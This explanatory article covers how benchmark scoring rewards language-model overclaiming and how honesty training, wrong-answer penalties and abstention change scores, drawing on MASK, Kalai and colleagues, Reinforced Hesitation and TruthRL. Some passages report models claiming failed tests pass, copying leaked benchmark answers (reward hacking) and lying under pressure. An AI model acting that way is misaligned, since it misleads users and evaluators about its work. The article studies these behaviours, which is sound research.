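# Benchmark Scores and Honesty in Language Models Trained to Stop Overclaiming

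## What overclaiming is and how it can raise a benchmark score

A language model overclaims when it asserts more than it knows, has done or has evidence for. Developers train their models to overclaim less because users cannot rely on a system that presents guesses as knowledge. They also compete on benchmark scores, and part of those scores may come from overclaiming. A model that stops overclaiming may therefore score lower than its predecessor without being any worse at the tasks.

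### Benchmarks and how graders mark them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, called items, and a rule for marking the answers. An evaluator runs the model on every item, marks each result and combines the marks, usually by averaging them, into a single headline score. Developers use this score to advertise a model, and leaderboards use it to rank models. Scale Labs, the benchmark site of the data company Scale AI, publishes many leaderboards. In October 2026, its leaderboard for SWE-Bench Pro V2 Full, a set of long software-engineering tasks, ranked Anthropic's Opus 5 first, with a score of 99.40, give or take 0.40.

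Marking varies considerably between benchmarks, and xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) has examples of most of the common methods. For DeepSearchQA, a set of questions that need several rounds of searching, graders compare the answer with a reference answer. In a test of writing fast code for graphics chips, the program must compile and reproduce the reference output before its speed counts. APEX-Agents consists of office projects, each with an expert checklist of yes-or-no criteria, and a project fully succeeds only if it meets every one. For GDPval-AA, the grader compares two models' documents and picks the better one, and the wins and losses go into an Elo rating, as in chess.

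Some leaderboards, such as Arena, rank models by the votes of ordinary users. In March 2026, the best models from four companies were within 25 Elo points of each other on Arena, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). With a gap that narrow, a small change in voters' preferences could change the order of the top models.

A score also depends on the harness, which is the set of prompts, tools, limits and scoring code used to run the benchmark. Scale Labs lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra twice on a drug-discovery benchmark, at 68.70 in one harness and 65.40 in another. The error margins overlap, so the gap may be due to chance.

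### Three forms of overclaiming

The first form is the confident guess. For example, a model with no information about when a small town opened its library answers "1911" as confidently as it would give the date of a famous battle. Most question-and-answer benchmarks report accuracy, the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. A blank and a wrong answer both earn nothing, so guessing can raise the score but not lower it.

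An undisclosed failure is a task that the model failed or left incomplete but reports as done. For example, a user asks for a bug fix and a test run, two tests still fail, and the model writes that everything passes. Whether this earns points depends on how the work is checked. In one of xAI's internal coding tests, the main part of the score drops to zero if the submitted code fails a hidden check, so a false report doesn't help. But a grader who reads a summary or compares two long documents may believe the report and give credit for work the model didn't do.

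Cheating, also called reward hacking, means getting a score in a way the task does not permit, without doing the intended work. For example, a model asked to research a hard question on the web might find the benchmark's answers posted online and copy the right one. By submitting that answer, the model implicitly claims to have done the research.

### Abstention, coverage and calibration

Abstention means declining to answer, or saying "I don't know". Coverage is the share of items the model answers, and accuracy when answering is the share of those answers that are correct. Some tests also have a wrong-answer penalty, so a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses points.

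In an invented example, a model takes a test of 100 questions. It has good grounds for its answers to 60 of them and gets 45 of those right. It guesses on the other 40 and gets 5 right. After honesty training, it knows as much as before but abstains on those 40, so its correct answers fall from 50 to 45 and its wrong answers fall from 50 to 15.

| | Guesses when unsure | Abstains when unsure |
|---|---|---|
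| Correct answers | 50 | 45 |
| Wrong answers | 50 | 15 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 45% |
| Coverage | 100% | 60% |
| Accuracy when answering | 50% | 75% |
| Points with a penalty of 1 per wrong answer | 0 | 30 |

Some published results can be broken down the same way. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's own documentation, reports results for Claude Mythos Preview on ECLeKTic, a multilingual test of factual knowledge. The model gave a wrong answer to 12.1% of the questions and said "Unsure" to 55.2%. If all the other answers were correct, its accuracy was 32.7% on the whole test and about 73% on the questions it answered.

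Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are correct. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes a common way to measure calibration. The evaluator asks the model questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems, and has it give a confidence between 0 and 100% with each answer. The evaluator then sorts the answers into ten bins by stated confidence (0 to 10%, 10 to 20%, and so on) and finds the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. The calibration error is the square root of the average squared difference, with fuller bins weighted more heavily, and zero is the best possible score. A model that gave every answer 85% confidence and got 45% of them right would have an error of 0.40.

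A model that knows very little can still be well calibrated if it reports low confidence. Calibration alone does not lower a score under plain accuracy, because a model that answers "1911, but I am only 20% sure" still gets the mark if the year is right. The score falls when the model declines to answer because its confidence is low.

### Honesty and accuracy in the MASK benchmark

A model is honest when what it says matches what it believes or has done, whether or not the belief is true. Honesty is easy to confuse with accuracy, and developers have sometimes presented tests of factual knowledge as tests of honesty. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) set out to measure the two separately in *The MASK Benchmark*.

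It is contentious to say that a model "believes" something, so the benchmark uses a working definition. A model's belief is the answer it consistently gives to a factual question when nothing pushes it towards another answer. A lie is a statement that differs from that belief and that the model makes intending someone to accept it as true. The benchmark does not check intent for each item, but its situations are designed so that a false statement could plausibly mislead a user or an audience.

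Each item concerns one checkable proposition, for instance that the San Diego Zoo keeps living woolly mammoths. The evaluator first asks the model about it three separate times in neutral terms. If the replies agree and the proposition is yes-or-no, the evaluator asks two related questions, and the model counts as holding the belief only if those answers are also consistent with it. In a separate conversation, the model receives a pressure prompt, which gives it a reason to state something false. The prompt might ask it to play a publicist with tickets to sell, or to continue an unfinished draft full of errors. A second language model identifies the position each reply takes on the proposition, and a program compares those positions.

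The statement can match the belief or contradict it, or there may be nothing to compare because the model evaded the question or had no stable belief. The honesty score is 1 minus the share of lies. To measure accuracy, the program compares the belief with the facts. A model that thinks China built the Great Wall mainly for symbolic purposes, and keeps saying so under pressure, is honest but wrong. Ren and colleagues also labelled 150 examples by hand, and their verdicts on lying agreed with the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. That is good enough for comparing models with very different honesty scores, but rather coarse for models with similar ones.

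They tested 30 models, none of which was plainly honest on more than 46% of the items. Among the ten models whose lying rates they tabulated, the rates ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. For 27 models, they also measured how accuracy and honesty varied with the amount of computation used in training. They used a rank correlation, which is 100% when two orderings agree completely and −100% when one reverses the other. Models trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 87.3%) but less honest (−59.9%).

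The negative figure needs some care because a forum post, also titled *The MASK Benchmark*, reports that other versions of the metric gave weaker correlations. Its authors were confident that honesty does not improve with scale, but not that it falls. The models date from early 2025 or before.

A reader of that post objected that a model can raise its score by evading or by having no stable beliefs. The authors replied under *The MASK Benchmark* that their appendix has a variant of the score without the no-belief cases. They kept it out of the main results because it would drop different items for different models. The objection has some weight, since evasions and missing beliefs make up roughly 25 to 35% of responses on the public leaderboard, according to Scale AI's *MASK* page, and all of them count in the model's favour.

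MASK also covers only part of overclaiming. According to *A Benchmark for Measuring Honesty in AI Systems*, another introduction to the project, it does not test for hallucinations (invented facts) or ordinary factual mistakes. A confident guess usually has no stable belief behind it, so MASK does not count it as a lie, and a model that often guesses could still score very well.

Scale AI last updated its MASK leaderboard on 19 September 2025. The top score was then 96.13, Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning scored 95.33, and the weakest models scored in the forties. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, a summary of tests by Concordia AI, shows a similarly wide spread, with only four models above 80 and 30% of models below 50. In October 2026, the Scale Labs overview page included the newest models in its rankings for other benchmarks but had no ranking for MASK.

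More recent figures come from developers, who do not all run the same test. xAI measured a dishonesty rate of 27% for Grok 4.20 on a modified version of MASK in April 2026. In August, it reported 1.90% for Grok 4.6, but on a version it calls MASK-Rectified, which no longer counts a response as a lie when the model is obviously playing a role. It is unclear from these two figures how much of the drop came from changes in the models and how much from changes in the scoring. The older Grok 4.5 had a rate of 0.67% on MASK-Rectified, so by that measure dishonesty rose slightly from Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6.

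### Four ways honesty training could lower a score

The simplest explanation for a lower score is that the model abstains where it used to guess. In the table above, this lowers accuracy by five points even though the model's knowledge is unchanged. An evaluator can check for this with a forced-answer test, which reruns the same items with abstention disallowed and should recover the points from lucky guesses. Training can also go too far and make the model abstain on questions it could have answered. The forced-answer test would recover those points too, but the model would still be less useful to users.

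A model may also give up forbidden shortcuts or deception that earned it points. Corrections to published scores suggest how large such a loss could be. In March 2026, Anthropic ran a better cheating detector over Claude Sonnet 4.6's results on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web-search questions, and found nine more answers that the model had reached by unintended routes. Anthropic marked them wrong without rerunning the questions, which lowered the unchanged model's score from 74.72% to 74.01%, according to the changelog in its *System Card* (2026). For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic removed the leaked answers and reran the 11 affected problems. The model still got 8 right, so marking all 11 wrong would have understated what it could do.

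Deception can also earn points within a test's rules. In MakeMeSay, a persuasion test that xAI uses, one model has to manipulate another into saying a secret word. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) mention in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* that making a model honest might also make it refuse harmless fictional role-play. A model that refuses to play the part scores badly on a test like MakeMeSay, even if it knows how to play it.

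Overclaiming can also influence graders. When people or other models choose between two answers, they may prefer the one that sounds certain to the one that admits a doubt, even if the substance is the same. Sounding certain has little effect on benchmarks that check a short answer against a key or run the code.

Finally, the training may reduce the model's abilities. Fine-tuning for honesty adjusts the same internal parameters that the model's other skills depend on, and Wang and colleagues list degraded capabilities as another possible side effect. The training could also reduce useful practice, because a model learns to solve hard problems by attempting them, and one rewarded for admitting defeat early may make fewer serious attempts. This is the only case in which the model has lost ability, so forcing it to answer would not recover the lost points.

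A model can stop overclaiming without its score falling. With a wrong-answer penalty, the abstaining model in the table scores 30 points higher. If the questions are open-ended and guesses are almost never right, abstaining barely lowers the score even under plain accuracy. A model that no longer takes shortcuts may do the work properly and get the same score, and one that detects its own failures may fix them. Several of these effects can occur in the same model, so an unchanged overall score may reflect fewer lucky guesses and more finished work.

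## The theory of scoring rules that reward guessing

### Why plain accuracy rewards every guess

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer or a blank earns 0. If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average. Answering therefore scores higher on average than abstaining whenever p is above 0.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that the best guess has a higher expected score than abstaining when right answers earn credit and wrong answers and abstentions earn none. The proof assumes that every question has at least one right answer that is not an abstention, and that the number of plausible answers is finite. At least one answer must then have some chance of being right, so giving it has an expected score above zero. The proof also covers models that can search the web, because a search may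 not find the answer.

The gain from a single guess can be tiny. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the paper, gives the example of a model asked for a birthday it doesn't know. If it answers "September 10", it has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Over 3,650 such questions it would get about 10 right, while a model that always answered "I don't know" would get none. On a multiple-choice test with four options, blind guessing would get about a quarter right.

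### How a penalty sets a threshold

Now suppose a wrong answer costs c points. Answering earns 1 point with probability p and loses c points with probability 1 − p, so on average it earns

p − c(1 − p).

Abstaining still earns 0. Answering is better only if p is greater than c(1 − p), which rearranges to p(1 + c) > c, and so to

p > c / (1 + c).

The right-hand side is the threshold, t. An evaluator who wants a particular threshold can set the penalty to c = t / (1 − t). For a threshold of 0.5 the penalty is 0.5/0.5 = 1, for 0.75 it is 0.75/0.25 = 3, and for 0.9 it is 0.9/0.1 = 9. The penalty rises steeply because a model that is right 90% of the time makes one mistake for every nine correct answers, and the penalty for that mistake has to cancel the nine points.

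The table gives the average score from answering at three levels of confidence. Wherever the number is negative, the model should abstain.

| Threshold t | Penalty c | 60% chance of being right | 80% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* misprints the penalty for the 0.75 threshold as 2, as Moon (2026) points out in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. The formula in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives a penalty of 3, and a penalty of 2 would put the threshold at about 0.67.

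Different point scales can set the same confidence threshold for answering. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the peer-reviewed version of the paper, give 0 for a wrong answer and t points for an abstention. With 75% credit for abstaining, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, so at a threshold of 0.85 a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. At a given threshold, the best decision is the same under these scales, but the scores are not comparable.

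### Penalties in human examinations

Examiners penalized people for wrong answers, or gave them the equivalent partial credit for blanks, long before anyone scored language models this way. Kalai and colleagues cite the Indian entrance exams JEE, NEET and GATE, the AMC contests of the Mathematical Association of America, and earlier versions of the American SAT, AP and GRE tests.

A small penalty removes the gain from blind guessing. With four options, a blind guess has a 25% chance of being right, so the formula gives a penalty of 0.25/0.75, or one third of a point. A candidate who can rule out one option has a one-in-three chance and still gains one ninth of a point on average by guessing.

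These exams state their marking rules in the instructions, so candidates can work out when a guess is worthwhile. Kalai and colleagues cite them as a precedent for doing the same with language models, but give no evidence on how the penalties changed candidates' behaviour. The formula predicts candidates' choices only if they want the highest average score and judge their own chances accurately. A cautious candidate with a 60% chance of being right might leave a question blank, even though answering would gain 0.2 points on average under a penalty of 1. A penalized score therefore depends on willingness to take risks as well as knowledge.

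### Why models have wrong answers to give

Scoring rules explain why a model would offer a doubtful answer, but not how plausible false answers arise. The first half of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* traces these to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining would lead to errors even if every statement in that text were true.

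Their argument compares generating statements with sorting them as true or false. Half the statements to be sorted are true ones from the source of the training text, and half are plausible false ones picked at random. An evaluator can use a language model to sort them by labeling a statement "valid" when the model gives it a probability above a certain cut-off, and "error" otherwise. Their main theorem is that the share of the model's generated statements that are false is at least twice the share of statements it sorts wrongly, minus two corrections. One correction is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with birthdays, where each person has 364 wrong dates. The other measures how miscalibrated the model is at the cut-off, and pretraining tends to keep it small.

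A model can easily tell correct text from errors where the text has patterns, as in spelling. But no pattern connects a stranger's name to a birthday, so a model can't tell the true date from a false one unless the date was in its training data. For arbitrary facts like these, "Why Language Models Hallucinate" shows that the hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely make mistakes about national capitals, which appear many times.

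The theorem applies to models that have only been pretrained and are still well calibrated. It does not show that hallucination is inevitable. In the paper's example, a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and says "I don't know" to everything else never hallucinates. Later training could teach a language model to abstain in a similar way, but the second half of the paper argues that benchmarks discourage developers from doing this.

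### How popular benchmarks mark an abstention

To support this argument, Kalai and colleagues looked at ten benchmarks featured on four influential leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine of them mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The nine include GPQA and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice tests), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam. On SWE-bench, a repair that fails the tests and an admission of uncertainty both count as failures.

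The exception is WildBench, in which a language model rates replies to real users on a scale from 1 to 10. Even there, the instructions give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations. An admission of ignorance may therefore score lower than a partly invented answer. The paper infers this from the instructions and does not test it by grading actual replies.

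Ten benchmarks are a small sample, but developers used several of them to advertise their models. The survey shows that the best-known tests rewarded guessing at that time. The claim that this is why hallucinations persist depends on how much developers let benchmark scores guide their choice of data and training methods. Kalai and colleagues argue that the scores have a strong influence, but they have no experiment that isolates it.

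They propose putting the rule into the instructions of existing benchmarks. Each question would include an instruction to answer only if the model is more than t confident, and would state the penalty for a mistake. Researchers had used penalties before, but mostly without telling the model about them and mostly in specialized hallucination tests. The authors think a few extra tests of that kind can't outweigh hundreds of benchmarks that reward guessing.

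Stating the threshold also makes the comparison fairer. A hidden penalty favours cautious models when it is high and bold ones when it is low. If the instructions state the threshold, a single model can do best at every threshold by answering exactly when its chance of being right is high enough to meet it. The authors call this behavioural calibration. An evaluator can check for it by running the same questions at several thresholds and comparing the rates of right and wrong answers, without asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage.

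### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions. A language model marks each reply correct, incorrect or not attempted by comparing it with the reference answer, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*. OpenAI published these results for o4-mini and GPT-5-thinking-mini, which the *GPT-5* system card lists as o4-mini's successor.

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
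|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Accuracy when answering | 24% | 46% |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty of 1 | −51 | −4 |

The older model, o4-mini, is two percentage points more accurate than GPT-5-thinking-mini but makes almost three times as many mistakes. With a wrong-answer penalty of c, o4-mini scores 24 − 75c points per 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26c. The scores are equal when 49c = 2, so any penalty above about 0.04 puts the newer model ahead. That penalty corresponds to a confidence threshold of only 4%. The published percentages are rounded to whole numbers, so the true break-even penalty could be from about 0.02 to 0.06.

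OpenAI has an interest in a scoring method that favours its newer model, but that model does not score well under every penalty. More than half of its answers are wrong, so with a penalty of 1 it would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

Kalai and colleagues later ran both models again, calling the newer one GPT-5-mini. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and left 63.2% unanswered. When told never to abstain, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%. The newer model's lower score therefore came from abstention, since it did slightly better than o4-mini when both had to guess.

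Judging by the same figures, the model seems to have chosen well when to abstain. When it was forced to answer, it gave about 62 more answers per 100 questions, but only about 6 more correct ones, or roughly one in ten.

### A test with four frontier models

The 2026 paper also shows how accuracy can count against a method that reduces errors. Kalai and colleagues gave SimpleQA to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They then added a simple consistency check, in which each model answers a question twice and judges whether its two answers agree. If they agree, it submits the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. These are the results when the questions did not mention any scoring rule:

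| | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Score with penalty of 1 | Score with penalty of 1 and check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The check lowered the accuracy of all four models but raised their scores under the penalty, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

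The researchers repeated the test with the rule stated in each question. When they told the models never to abstain, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46, while the other three models, which had rarely abstained, stayed within a point of their earlier scores. With a stated penalty of 1, the check again improved every model's score. It also raised accuracy slightly when there was no penalty, but there the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, so that gain doesn't show how much accuracy a model loses by abstaining.

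### Scoring an answer together with a confidence

A benchmark can ask a model for its best answer and its confidence in that answer, then score both, so that the model doesn't have to choose between answering and abstaining. For this to work, the model must get its best expected score by reporting its true confidence. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. A well-known example is the Brier score, (q − y)², where q is the stated confidence, y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower scores are better.

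Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. If the model states 70%, its Brier score is 0.3² = 0.09 when the answer is right and 0.7² = 0.49 when it is wrong. The average is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If the model claims to be certain, the average rises to 0.30, and claiming either 90% or 50% gives 0.25. In general, if the true probability is p and the stated confidence is q, the average is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The second term is zero when q equals p, and any other value of q makes the score worse.

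Some rules that look similar lack this property. If the evaluator used the absolute difference between q and y instead of the squared difference, stating 70% would give an average penalty of 0.42 and claiming certainty would give 0.30, so the rule would reward exaggeration.

If an evaluator uses the Brier score alone, a model could receive a perfect score of 0 by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Kalai and colleagues raise the same objection to treating calibration error as a measure of hallucination. To prevent this, the evaluator can award 1 point for a right answer and subtract the Brier score. A model that reports its true confidence p then earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average. This increases with p, so the best strategy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its probability truthfully. An honest model therefore gives the same answers as one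 that bluffs, and loses no accuracy.

The combined score can also be derived from thresholds. Suppose an evaluator accepts an answer only if its stated confidence is above t, then awards 1 − t points for a right answer and deducts t for a wrong one. Averaging this score over every threshold from 0 to 1 gives exactly half the combined score. Moon notes that, more generally, proper scoring rules are mixtures of scores at individual thresholds. An evaluator who can't decide on one threshold can therefore use the Brier score to cover all of them.

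### Objections to stated thresholds

Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Ideally, the penalty would match the harm a wrong answer causes, but that depends on the question, the use and the user. Kalai and colleagues accept this, but reply that a stated threshold allows objective marking even if someone picked it at random. Their reply works for comparing models on a test, but it is less convincing as a guide to everyday behaviour because, as they concede in the 2026 version of the paper, users rarely state a threshold when they ask a question. A model might follow a stated threshold closely and still guess freely when nobody states one.

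The derivation assumes that only the average score matters, which is reasonable for a benchmark with thousands of questions, but users may differ in how much they fear a mistake. A stated threshold lets each user express this, provided that one model can serve them all. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports an argument that it can't, because a model has limited capacity and cannot be optimized for every penalty at once. This is compatible with the claim that a single model could be best at every threshold, because that claim describes an ideal model. Experiments are needed to show whether a real model can come close, and several groups have since trained models with such penalties.

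The most serious practical objection is that models may ignore the instruction. Moon tested this on 12 versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters). With a stated threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. An extra line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. The models responded to this permission to abstain, but hardly at all to the threshold's value. With the extra line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by only 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same change lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although the rule calls for more abstention at a higher threshold.

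Moon also showed the models their own answers, with a stated probability that each answer was right, so the models only had to compare that probability with the threshold. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly.

Larger models respond more to the threshold, though not reliably. The four frontier models in the 2026 paper abstained more as the threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 each would have scored higher by never answering. Wording matters for some larger models too. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, using a prompt that worked for GPT-4o. With 13 of the 20 paraphrases the researchers tried, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%.

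A model can also follow the instruction and score badly because it misestimates its chance of being right. With a penalty of 3, an estimate of 90% implies an average gain of 0.6 points from answering. If the true chance is 60%, the model loses 0.6 points on average.

One reply is that the test is meant to expose these failures. Another is to stop letting the model decide whether to answer. Moon had each model answer every question and then judge whether its answer was correct. He used questions with known answers to convert these judgements into probabilities, and kept only the answers whose probability was above the threshold. This accepted 46% of the answers at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9, and the accuracy of the accepted answers rose from 71% to 89%.

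The method clearly beat the models' own decisions at a threshold of 0.5, but at 0.75 the difference was too small to be sure of. It also needed suitable questions for the conversion. When Moon derived the probabilities from one set of trivia questions and applied them to another at the 0.75 threshold, the accepted answers scored worse than abstaining on every question would have.

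## Training experiments on admitting uncertainty

Stating a penalty in the prompt often has little effect on a model, so several groups have built the penalty into training instead. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that earned the most reward. For questions with known answers, the usual version rewards only right answers, as plain accuracy does.

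Rewarding a model only for accuracy can make it less willing to admit ignorance. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, tested this on two open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B (the B stands for billions of parameters). Before training, the models abstained on 8 to 16% of questions on average, depending on the model and on whether it could consult retrieved documents. After training with a reward for accuracy alone, they abstained on 2% or less. Wei and colleagues cite *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) for the explanation that a right-or-wrong reward scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer.

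Earlier researchers taught models to abstain by adding training examples in which the correct response was to admit uncertainty, as in *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang and colleagues, 2023). These examples can go out of date because a model's knowledge changes during training. The newer experiments change the reward instead, so the model learns from its own successes and failures when to abstain.

### Reinforced Hesitation

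In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) describe a training method they call Reinforced Hesitation. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses c points. They trained a separate model for each value of c and used the c = 0 model as the baseline.

Researchers first tested whether a warning in the prompt would be enough. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, questions from three benchmarks and told them they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a mistake. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time. On 1,273 medical questions from MedQA, no model ever abstained, although they got between 6% and 36% wrong. The warning did affect some models on GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. GPT-4o's abstention rate there rose from 4.9% with no stated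 penalty to 20.8% with a penalty of 100, but at that penalty a model should abstain unless it is more than 99% sure.

The models sometimes mentioned the risk and answered anyway. In one GSM8K problem with a penalty of 5, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that the problem was ambiguous and that "I don't know" was the safest reply, then gave a wrong number. These models date from 2025 or earlier. The newer ones that Kalai and colleagues tested responded somewhat more to a stated penalty.

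For the main experiment, Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3 1.7B on 80,000 logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The model had to work out who was which from their statements, and its prompt allowed it to answer "I don't know". Without a penalty for wrong answers, it answered nearly every puzzle and was right about 84% of the time. With a penalty of 1, it got 77.5% of the puzzles right and abstained on 19.5%. Its accuracy on the puzzles it answered rose to about 95% at a penalty of 1, 97% at 2 and over 99% at 10. At a penalty of 20, it stopped answering. The paper's error rates for the puzzles are not fully consistent. They are below 2% in the main text but 10 to 15% at the highest penalties in an appendix caption, though in both places they fall as the penalty rises.

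Models trained with penalties of 1 to 10 abstained selectively, on roughly 5 to 15% of the easy puzzles and 60 to 95% of the hard ones. Partway through training, the penalty-10 model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles, but by the end it abstained on only about 10%. Stopping the training early would therefore have produced a much more cautious model.

No version was best under every scoring rule. With no penalty for mistakes, the baseline model scored highest, at 0.84 points per puzzle. With a 20-point penalty for each mistake, it scored −2.36, while the penalty-10 model scored 0.56.

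### The same penalties in mathematics and medicine

Mohamadi and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3.5 4B on the two hardest levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems. They trained it on 3,994 problems and tested it on 2,538 others, with 16 attempts at each.

| Penalty in training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
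| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

A penalty of 1 nearly halved the wrong answers and lowered accuracy by less than one point. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 reduced wrong answers by only another 2.5 points and lowered accuracy by 19 points, so nearly eight right answers were lost for every mistake avoided. That is worthwhile only for a user who considers a mistake at least eight times as bad as a right answer is good. The team used the same 2,538 problems to choose which stage of training to report and to measure the results, so the results may be slightly too favorable.

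Accuracy fell much further on medical questions. Qwen3 1.7B, trained on 25,600 multiple-choice questions from the MedMCQA dataset, got 50% right without a penalty, 32% with a penalty of 1 and 6% with a penalty of 5. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 50% to 59% and then 87%. The loss was probably steeper because this model was unsure of far more questions. On MATH, the baseline model was right nearly nine times out of ten, so most of its answers were still worth giving under a modest penalty.

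As a control, the medical experiment also tested the model before any penalty training. The model abstained on 6.6% of questions when its prompt stated a penalty of 1, and on 5.9% when the prompt stated a penalty of 5. The changes in its behaviour therefore came from the training, not the wording of the prompt.

Training a separate model for every penalty is inconvenient, so the team also tried to train one model for all of them. They varied the penalty at random during training on MATH and stated it in each prompt. This model's abstention rate rose by only 8 points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points across the separate models. A model trained with a constant penalty of 3.6, the average of the values used, did slightly better. Mohamadi and colleagues report that a 2026 study by Wu and colleagues had a similar result, with a model that did not adapt to the threshold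 in its prompt. In theory, a single model can be best at every threshold, but these experiments did not produce one.

### Passing abstained questions to another model

An abstention can signal that a question needs a different model. Mohamadi and colleagues arranged their models in a cascade, where each question goes first to the most cautious model. If it abstains, the question goes to the next most cautious, and so on until one answers.

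On MATH, a cascade of the four penalized models got 88.5% of the problems right and 6.9% wrong, using an average of 1.5 model calls per problem. The baseline model had the same accuracy but got 11.4% wrong. Adding the baseline model to the end of the cascade raised accuracy to 90.0% and errors to 10.0%. A simpler method, running the baseline model 16 times and taking its most common answer, got 91.1% right. The cascade therefore takes less computation to run and offers control over errors, but it requires training all the models first.

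Asking the same model again also helps, because its reasoning varies. On the logic puzzles, the penalty-1 model got 77.5% right with one attempt and 92.5% with up to 64, while the share of replies that were neither right nor abstentions rose from 3% to 7%. The model could evidently solve many of the puzzles it had first declined, so its lower accuracy did not mean it had lost the ability to solve them. However, it had up to 64 attempts, while the baseline model had only one.

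### TruthRL and the choice of baseline

TruthRL uses the same reward, with the penalty fixed at 1. Wei and colleagues trained their models on CRAG, a set of factual questions that each come with up to 50 web pages for reference, and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets.

The training method, GRPO, has the model answer each question several times and compares the reward for each answer with the group's average. With a right-or-wrong reward, an abstention gets the same reward as a wrong answer, so a group containing only abstentions and wrong answers does not train the model to prefer abstaining. With the three-valued reward, an abstention gets more than the group's average whenever the group contains more wrong answers than right ones. Training therefore encourages abstention on questions the model usually gets wrong and discourages it on those it usually gets right.

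These are the average results on the four question sets. "Prompted" means the original model, which was allowed to answer "I don't know" but had no further training.

| Model | Accuracy, prompted | Accuracy, accuracy-only training | Accuracy, TruthRL | Wrong, prompted | Wrong, accuracy-only training | Wrong, TruthRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B with documents | 37.7% | 52.2% | 44.4% | 54.1% | 47.7% | 18.8% |
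| Llama 3.1 8B without documents | 32.1% | 36.7% | 31.0% | 53.1% | 63.3% | 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B with documents | 38.6% | 47.9% | 37.6% | 46.5% | 50.1% | 14.6% |
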